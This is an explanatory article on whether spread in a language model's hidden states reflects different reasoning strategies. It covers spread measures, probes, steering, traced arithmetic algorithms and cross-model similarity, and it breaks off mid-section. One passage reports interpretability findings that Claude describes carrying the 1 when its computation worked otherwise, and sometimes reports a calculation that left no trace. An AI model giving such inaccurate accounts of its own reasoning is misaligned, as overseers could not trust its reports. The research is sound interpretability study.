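# When Spread in a Language Model's Hidden States Reflects Different Reasoning Strategies

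## What is measured, and what counts as a different strategy

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While it runs, it converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers measure how widely these points spread, and some interpret a wide spread as a sign that the model is solving problems in different ways.

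If spread in a model's hidden states reflects different reasoning strategies, measuring it would have practical uses. Many systems sample a batch of solutions to a hard problem and keep the best one, which helps little when every solution repeats the same idea. People who oversee a model would also like to know how it reached an answer without relying on its own explanation. A number computed from hidden states would serve both purposes with little compute. Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, based a method for diversifying solutions on the hope that spread reflects strategy, though they concede that there is "no one-to-one equivalence" between activations and reasoning paths. How closely the two correspond, and under what conditions, is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "spread" and "strategy" mean.

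### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

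*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines the open model Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each. With the starting vectors counted as layer 0, a solution of 1,000 tokens produces 41,000 hidden states, or about 210 million numbers.

Researchers therefore pick a layer and a token position, and this choice limits what they can measure. Sahoo and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. Khanh and colleagues read the hidden state at the newest token of several unfinished solutions, first after 100 tokens and then every 500 tokens. If one solution is still restating the problem at its hundredth token while another is already calculating, the distance between their hidden states partly reflects a difference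 in pace. Other researchers follow the whole trajectory, which is the path of hidden states at one layer as the model writes each token.

### Four measures of spread

Call the chosen hidden states h₁ to h_N, and let H be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The simplest measure compares directions, two vectors at a time:

cosine distance between a and b = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the dot product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The lengths of the vectors cancel out, so the distance depends only on their directions. It is 0 for vectors pointing the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The mean pairwise cosine distance of a set is the average over all pairs. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used cosine distance this way to score sets of written mathematical solutions, but they took the vectors from a separate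 text-embedding model, not from the model that solved the problems.

Volume treats the whole set at once. Two vectors drawn from the origin span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and the idea extends to any number. The squared volume of the solid equals det(HᵀH), the determinant of the table of dot products between the vectors. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, work with this form. Khanh and colleagues add the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

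volume score = log det(I + HᵀH)

The determinant in this formula equals the sum of the squared volumes of all subsets of the vectors, with the empty subset counting as 1. Khanh and colleagues wanted the sum so that a set could not score well with most of its vectors bunched together and one far away. But the subsets include each vector on its own, and the squared "volume" of a single vector is its squared length, so length directly affects the score.

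Vector length can affect the determinant more than direction does. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart. The empty subset and each single vector contribute 1 to the determinant, and the pair contributes 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, for a total of 3.19. If the vectors are at right angles, the pair contributes 1 and the determinant rises by about a quarter, to 4. If the cosine stays at 0.9 but both lengths double, the determinant nearly quadruples, to 1 + 4 + 4 + 3.04 = 12.04. Leaving out the identity matrix does not remove the problem, since the plain areas in the three cases are 0.44, 1 and 1.74. For volume to describe direction alone, the vectors must first be rescaled to equal length.

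Effective rank comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced it in *The Effective Rank*. Any matrix has a list of singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the extent of its columns along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. The effective rank is 1 if one direction carries everything, and equals the number of directions if they all carry equal shares. Roy and Vetterli proved that it never exceeds the ordinary rank, which counts every direction in use, however slightly. They also proved that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves it unchanged, but doubling one of two perpendicular unit vectors lowers it from 2 to 1.89.

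Two details make published values of effective rank hard to compare. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) subtracts the mean activation before computing it, which the original definition does not do. With only two vectors, subtracting the mean leaves both on a single line, so the effective rank is 1 whatever the angle between them. Effective rank also cannot exceed the number of vectors. When the vectors are the tokens of one answer, a 50-token answer can have a value of at most 50, while a longer answer can have a higher one.

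In *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use effective rank to measure exploration during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. They write that a model whose ordinary rank has levelled off seems to have "a fixed number of reasoning strategies". But rank counts directions, and nothing in its definition ties one direction to one strategy, so that link needs separate evidence.

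The remaining measure identifies clusters, groups of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. A common procedure, k-means, places k centres μ₁ to μₖ to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The researcher chooses k, and the procedure returns k groups even when the points have no natural grouping. The number of clusters therefore means little unless the researcher also checks that the gaps between groups are large compared with the distances inside them. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) asks whether distinct reasoning strategies form separable clusters. Lee and colleagues use "clusters" for groups of written solutions that a judge sorted by method, without using hidden states.

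The measures can disagree about the same points:

| Set of vectors | Mean cosine distance | det(I + HᵀH) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of length 1, cosine 0.9 | 0.10 | 3.19 | 1.62 |
| Two of length 1, at right angles | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Two of length 2, cosine 0.9 | 0.10 | 12.04 | 1.62 |
| Four of length 1, in two identical pairs at right angles | 0.67 | 9.00 | 2.00 |
| Four of length 1, every pair at cosine 1/3 | 0.67 | 13.89 | 3.87 |

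The two sets of four have the same mean distance, but only one has clusters. Its two tight clusters are the pattern a researcher would hope to see if four solutions used two strategies. Volume and effective rank are both higher for the set without clusters, so either measure can be large even when there are no distinct groups.

### Approach and mechanism

"Strategy" is as loose a word as "spread". It can mean the approach, which is the method visible in a written solution, or the mechanism, which is the computation the network carries out to reach its answer.

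Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions to the same problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use (algebra or geometry, say), how they set up the problem (introducing an auxiliary function or substituting directly), or the viewpoint they take (coordinates or classical figures). Differences in wording, notation or layout do not count. A reader can apply this definition using only the text of the solutions.

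Mechanism is much harder to establish, and it can differ from what the model writes, even for a simple sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computes the rough size of the answer, another computes the last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reverse-engineered three other models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm.

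Suppose one of those three models also explained its sum by carrying the 1. Its solution would then have the same approach as Claude's but, if both accounts are right, a different mechanism. Claude could also reach 95 through the same two paths but explain that it added 60 to 36 and subtracted 1. Its written approach would then be different, but its mechanism would be the same.

Approach and mechanism are harder to separate in longer solutions, because every token a model writes becomes input for the next. If the model writes down a carried digit and later uses it, the written method is part of the computation. But whether the model used the method it wrote down has to be checked case by case. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that their tools found no trace of. A claim about strategy therefore has to specify whether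 it is about approach or mechanism, because evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Solutions, problems and models

When a researcher compares hidden states from several solutions to one problem, the question stays the same, so its topic and format cannot explain the spread, though differences in the solutions' wording, length and pace still can. Lee and colleagues' definition of approach applies directly only to this kind of comparison.

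Comparing different problems removes that protection. *The Geometry of Thought* measures hidden states across law, science, code and mathematics. Huang and colleagues compute effective rank over a whole dataset and interpret its growth as growing diversity of reasoning strategies. Vocabulary, subject and often answer format change from problem to problem, so a model could apply one general method to a contract and an equation and still produce hidden states that lie far apart.

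Hidden states from two different models cannot be meaningfully compared by measuring the distance between them. They may differ in size, and even when the sizes match, the fifth number in one has no particular relation to the fifth number in the other. Researchers instead check whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores this similarity in arrangement from 0 to 1. A difference in arrangement between two models is not evidence that either uses several strategies.

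### Probes, steering and the three tests

One of the two tools that recur in this research is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a solution is algebraic or geometric. A linear probe scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers test the probe on examples they kept out of its training. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts the label. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or whether the probe is detecting the labeled property or something correlated with it.

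Steering changes the hidden states while the model runs. Researchers usually add a vector v, scaled by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. They often compute v as the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of examples. Adding v usually changes a hidden state's length as well as its direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead rotates the state towards a target and keeps its length fixed, which is useful because length strongly affects volume.

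With these tools in hand, a claim that spread reflects strategy can face three tests.

Evidence that a model uses different strategies should be independent of the geometry of its hidden states. People can identify different approaches by reading the solutions and sorting them. To identify different mechanisms, researchers can trace the computation, or train a small network whose algorithm they can work out. If the only evidence for two strategies is that the hidden states form two clusters, it is circular to argue that the clusters reflect different strategies. The name of a benchmark is also weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues labelled questions as deductive, inductive or abductive according to the dataset they came from, so the labels reflect the kind of reasoning each benchmark was meant to elicit, not what the model did.

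**Does the link survive when confounds are held fixed?** A confound is anything besides strategy that moves hidden states apart, such as length, format or topic. Controlling for one can reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) relates the difficulty of programming-contest problems to how directly the hidden states travel. The raw correlation was negative for all the models compared, but after adjustment for length it became positive for the models trained to reason.

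Researchers can control for a confound by comparing only cases that match on it, or by fitting a regression that predicts the hidden states from the confound, subtracting the prediction and repeating the analysis on what remains. Subtraction fails when the confound and the strategy label coincide completely. If every deductive question comes from one dataset and every inductive question from another, removing the dataset's influence also removes any trace of deduction that a linear probe could have found. If the probe then falls to chance, that shows only that the experiment could not separate strategy from dataset, and does not show that the model reasons the same way on both kinds of question.

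**Does changing the geometry change the strategy more than a random change of equal size?** The random comparison is necessary because a hard enough push to the hidden states in almost any direction will disturb what a model writes. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that two pushes of equal length can have unequal effects, since a network's output responds more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their pushes by how much each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Similarly, when *Refit the Probe* (2026) deletes a direction from the hidden states, it compares the damage with that from deleting random directions along which the states vary about as much, to within 20%.

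The choice of random directions matters too. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to any direction a researcher is studying. Luo and colleagues tested a direction in Qwen3-14B meant to make the model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). The cosines between random directions and this one had a standard deviation of only 0.014. The tested direction moved the behaviour score by 4.23, more than any of 320 such random directions did.

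The team then built a harder comparison from the same pairs of examples by randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as the positive one. Now 4 of 320 directions did better than the real one, which missed the threshold set in advance. All four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction, so the swapping had left much of that direction intact. A steering result can look too weak when the control resembles the target, or too strong when the control is easy to beat.

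A steering experiment also has to measure the strategy itself, because steering might raise accuracy or produce more varied sentences while the model still solves the problem in the same way. Researchers have to sort the steered solutions by method to test for a change in approach, or trace the computation again after steering to test for a change in mechanism.

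## Arithmetic, where the algorithm can be traced

Researchers can trace a computation most completely in a small network that has learned a single task. The best-studied task is addition modulo a prime. The sum of two numbers modulo 59 is their ordinary sum, minus 59 if that sum is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can run them all. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on this task. They concluded that very similar networks, given the same data, can learn two different algorithms. These networks are a rare test case because the evidence for two mechanisms comes from the computation, not from distances between hidden states.

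Zhong and colleagues' main examples were networks with one layer. A layer consists of attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the result through many simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard network with a variant whose attention gives every token the same fixed weight, so it can only add the tokens' vectors together.

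### Two ways to add on a circle

After training, the starting vectors for the numbers lie on circles in both networks. On one such circle, the number a sits at the point

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that sets the spacing. With k = 1, each step from one number to the next is about 6.1 degrees.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found such circles in a standard network and proposed an algorithm that uses them, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. On a clock face, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the two angles add up and pass the top. The network holds cosines and sines, not angles, so it needs the addition formulas:

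cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Together these give the point on the circle for a + b. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of subtracting 59. To score a candidate answer c, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for c:

clock logit = cos w(a + b − c)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The addition formulas require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Standard attention, unlike fixed attention, can do this because it multiplies the tokens' vectors by weights that also depend on the tokens.

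The pizza algorithm needs no such multiplication. It starts from the average of the two points:

(E(a) + E(b)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This midpoint lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Doubling the midpoint's angle does this, because the two ends of a line are 180 degrees apart and doubling makes them coincide. Neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

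pizza logit = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

For 40 + 30 with k = 1, the number 40 sits at 244.1 degrees, at the point (−0.437, −0.899), and 30 sits at 183.1 degrees, at (−0.999, −0.053). The clock route computes the cosine of the sum as 0.437 − 0.048 = 0.389 and the sine as 0.898 + 0.023 = 0.921, which gives an angle of 67.1 degrees, or 11 steps from zero. The pizza route computes the midpoint, (−0.718, −0.476), which lies at 213.6 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 427.1 degrees, and subtracting 360 leaves 67.1 again.

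The sum 20 + 50 also equals 11 modulo 59, but these two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle:

| | 40 + 30 | 20 + 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: angle of the result | 67.1° | 67.1° |
| Clock: logit for 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clock: logit for 12 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Pizza: angle of the midpoint | 213.6° | 33.6° |
| Pizza: distance of the midpoint from the centre | 0.862 | 0.027 |
| Pizza: angle after doubling | 67.1° | 67.1° |
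| Pizza: logit for 11 | 0.862 | 0.027 |
| Pizza: logit for 12 | 0.857 | 0.026 |

The pizza route finds the right angle for 20 + 50, but the midpoint is so close to the centre that a little noise would hide the angle. Even with the clock, 11 scores only slightly higher than 12 on a single circle. The networks therefore use several circles with different values of k and add up the scores, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.4% with three.

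The formula |cos t| − |sin t| is also cruder than the computation in trained networks. On one circle, it would put 40 + 30 at 70.3 degrees, slightly closer to 12 than to the correct answer, 11. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the neurons of a pizza network get a better result by together approximating an integral.

### Why the circle alone does not tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues scored how closely the number vectors follow circular waves, and both networks scored about 99.8%. Measures of spread don't distinguish the networks either. For 59 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the mean cosine distance is 1.017, the effective rank is 2 and det(I + HᵀH) is about 930, whether the network goes on to use the clock or the pizza algorithm.

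The team distinguished the networks partly by comparing gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when the vector for a or for b changes slightly. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the two vectors matters, so the two gradients are identical. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99.37% in the fixed-attention network and 33.36% in the standard one.

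Another measure tests whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. It divides the score's variation among pairs with the same difference by its variation among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in the fixed-attention network, where the difference accounted for most of the variation, and 0.85 in the standard network.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all circles but one. The fixed-attention network then failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

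When the team varied the strength of attention between fixed and standard, most networks switched algorithms at a fairly sharp point, but some fell between the two. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network can use some of its circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular number vectors. In the rest, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, and the team did not explain those networks' algorithms.

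### One algorithm or two?

Overlapping groups of researchers published two replies in 2025. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out a more general procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both.

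A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem does not apply exactly. But a neuron that follows a wave around one of the circles is active only for a band of answers, which narrows the choice in a similar way. With several waves of different spacing, only the right answer scores well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of waves needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also counted the waves in trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, and found the same logarithmic growth in all three.

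Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that both networks implement the same algorithm through equivalent geometry. They model the input to a neuron as the sum of two waves:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. If the two phases are equal, the cosine formula turns this into

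(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The numbers a and b now enter only through the two brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Every neuron attached to that circle receives some mixture of the same two coordinates, so the neurons' inputs trace out a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs need four coordinates and trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither shape is the single circle that the clock algorithm requires.

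The researchers then tested this on a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. In the designs with fixed attention and standard attention, these pairs clustered where a equals b, as expected if the phases are equal. A statistical distance between these two designs' patterns was 0.034, compared with 0.172 between standard attention and a design that receives the two number vectors side by side and learns a torus.

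The equivalence is incomplete. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in the standard-attention networks also respond to a wave in a + b, which the clock's multiplication would produce. They treat this as a minor effect of attention. When they applied the older gradient measure to their own networks, the distance between fixed and standard attention was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference in their table, although individual networks overlapped.

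The gradients also limit what we can conclude from the disc. If a network's neurons received only the midpoint, its two gradients would be equal, and a score of 33% rules that out. The neurons must also depend on something else about the vectors. That dependence could lie in the last 1% of the variance, or it could appear only when someone alters the vectors in ways that no actual number produces. Measuring where most of the variance lies cannot distinguish these possibilities.

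Clock and pizza are still different algorithms as defined, but trained networks now seem to fall along a range between them. Networks with standard attention seem to mostly compute midpoints and add some multiplication. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on how detailed a description of a mechanism has to be, so anyone who claims that two networks use different strategies also has to specify the level of detail.

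In these networks, geometric spread fails in both directions as a sign of different algorithms. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared have number vectors with the same spread, yet they respond differently to changes in their inputs and fail on different questions. The torus and the disc differ in spread, with effective ranks of about 4 and 2, yet Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard them as versions of one algorithm.

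### Adding 36 and 59 in large models

A large language model learns addition from ordinary text along with everything else, so its arithmetic is much harder to isolate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" stand in for the neurons. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise. The researchers traced which features drove which others, then suppressed or replaced some of them in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

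For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues traced the two parallel paths that Anthropic's shorter account describes. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. On the other path, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which feeds one for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. In the conversation where the model later said it had carried the 1, they found the same features behind its answer.

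The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is also active on text that does not look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model uses part of the same mechanism for a sum and a journal citation, even though the two share almost no vocabulary and their hidden states probably lie far apart.

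This evidence is strong for the examples where Lindsey and colleagues intervened, but we can infer little from it about how often the model works this way. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Kantamneni and Tegmark approached addition through geometry, in the three open models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. Their helix combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding 36 and 59 on each circle gives:

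| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error changes the answer. On the circle of ten they are 36 degrees apart, so the same error is much less likely to change the last digit. This split between approximate size and last digit resembles the rough path and the last-digit path in Claude, although the evidence comes from different models.

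To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number's token, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. Inserting the hidden state for the correct number raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A state rebuilt from the nine terms of the helix raised it by 7.21. A state rebuilt from the nine directions of greatest variance, chosen by spread alone, raised it by 6.13.

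In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the cosine formula, and say the clock may be one of several methods the model combines. The missing step matters because in Zhong and colleagues' networks, both the clock and the pizza start with numbers on a circle and end with a score for a + b.

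In an earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described some of the same models quite differently. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that they add with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to get most arithmetic right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

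They tested each rule by switching off all the neurons that followed it. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The model still solved most of the covered problems, partly because it uses several unrelated rules on each one.

The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the circle that repeats every two numbers, and one that responds to a range of answers could be using the line or the largest circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with waves that had the same periods as the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a role but call them part of a more complex mechanism. As with the clock and the pizza, whether the model has one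 algorithm or dozens of rules depends partly on the level of description.

### Several mechanisms in one hidden state

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the existing hidden state, so contributions from different paths end up in the same vector. Suppose that at the last token of a sum, the rough path has added a vector u, the last-digit path a vector v, and everything else a vector r. For a second sum, call them u′, v′ and r′. If the three kinds of contribution lie at right angles to one another, the distance between the two hidden states h and h′ follows from

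‖h − h′‖² = ‖u − u′‖² + ‖v − v′‖² + ‖r − r′‖²

Changing 36 + 59 to 36 + 58 changes the last digit, so v changes and the states move apart. The model could still be using both paths in the same way for both sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this kind of mixture in GPT-J, where they could model the hidden state at the last token as a sum of helices for a, b and a + b.

Clusters in such a space can easily mislead. If v varies more than u and r, k-means with ten centres will sort the sums by their last digit, giving ten clusters even though the model uses only one way of adding. A single cluster does not correspond to a single mechanism either, since every state in the cluster for sums ending in 5 contains contributions from two mechanisms.

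A strategy would form its own cluster only if the model used some path for certain problems but not others, and that path added a large enough vector. Suppose other contributions already put two states 10 units apart, and an extra path adds to one of them a vector of length 1, at right angles to the line between them. The distance rises to √101, or about 10.05, an increase of half a percent. The extra path could still determine the answer, which is why the studies of large models relied on switching off or replacing components.

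### Grouping by computation instead of distance

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a method that groups a neuron's activity by what it does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied it to the MLP neurons of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced the earlier neurons that drove a neuron's activity and the later neurons that used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes", one for each role the neuron plays. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

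A neuron's activations in two texts can therefore belong together even if the texts have nothing in common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Grouping by computation still involves a choice, because a method that gives more weight to what activates a neuron may split cases that a method based on its output would join.

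Modes are clusters based on computation, but they describe the roles of a single neuron, not strategies for a whole problem. An addition in Llama 3-8B uses many neurons across many layers. If most neurons have only one important role, then strategies must differ mainly in which neurons work together, and counting each neuron's modes will not reveal those differences. To find them, researchers would have to trace the whole circuit behind each answer and group the answers by circuit.

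Nikankin and colleagues used the numbers in an arithmetic problem and its correct answer to predict which heuristic neurons the model would rely on. Switching off those neurons lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. But the sets of neurons overlap between problems. For example, two sums with even first numbers can share one heuristic and differ in the others, so grouping problems entirely by the model's computation may still not divide them into separate strategies.

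## Comparing different models on the same problems

Tracing the circuit behind every answer is laborious, and researchers have to repeat it for each new model. An easier approach is to give several models the same problems and check whether their hidden states arrange the problems in similar ways. Most researchers measure this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). If models that reason alike also arrange problems alike, a low CKA score would suggest different strategies.

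### How CKA works

Suppose two models process the same n problems. Let X be a matrix with one row for each problem, containing the first model's hidden states, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Equivalently, each model gives an n × n table of dot products between problems, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector.

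Rotating all of a model's hidden states or multiplying them by the same constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along a single direction changes it.

CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions. The diagonal of each table contains the squared lengths of the vectors, which are never negative. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the other entries are small, and two tables with large diagonals look alike whatever the vectors represent. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices. If both have P dimensions, the expected score is about

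P / (P + n + 1)

For P = 3,000, the chance level is 0.94 with 200 inputs, 0.79 with 800 and 0.09 with 30,000. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers their chance level by an amount that depends on the model and layer.

Ordinary CKA can be high even when one model's inputs are shuffled so that the rows no longer match. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was as high for shuffled data as for correctly matched data. A debiased version, which removes the diagonal's influence, was about zero for the shuffled data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding pure noise to a language model's averaged hidden states raises ordinary CKA but not the debiased version.

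### The convergence hypothesis

Interest in these comparisons grew after Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence used neighbour overlap instead of CKA. For each input, they found its nearest neighbours in each of two models and counted how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Using Wikipedia images and their captions, they also found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

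In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of language and vision models and used shuffled pairings to correct for chance. The correlation between CKA and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

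That conclusion is now in dispute. Like Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues took the best score among all pairs of layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting such a maximum can itself remove the CKA trend. When they compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected score still rose with the size of the language model. It therefore remains open whether models converge in their overall geometry. Either way, the hypothesis is about how models represent inputs, and two models could represent a problem the same way but solve it differently.

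### Similar hidden states on problems that models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They studied 16 models from 8 families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most of the analysis uses the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. The models were given 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). Usama and Chang recorded every layer's hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They called a problem hard if at most 4 of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least 10 did.

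The models' hidden states were more alike on the problems they failed:

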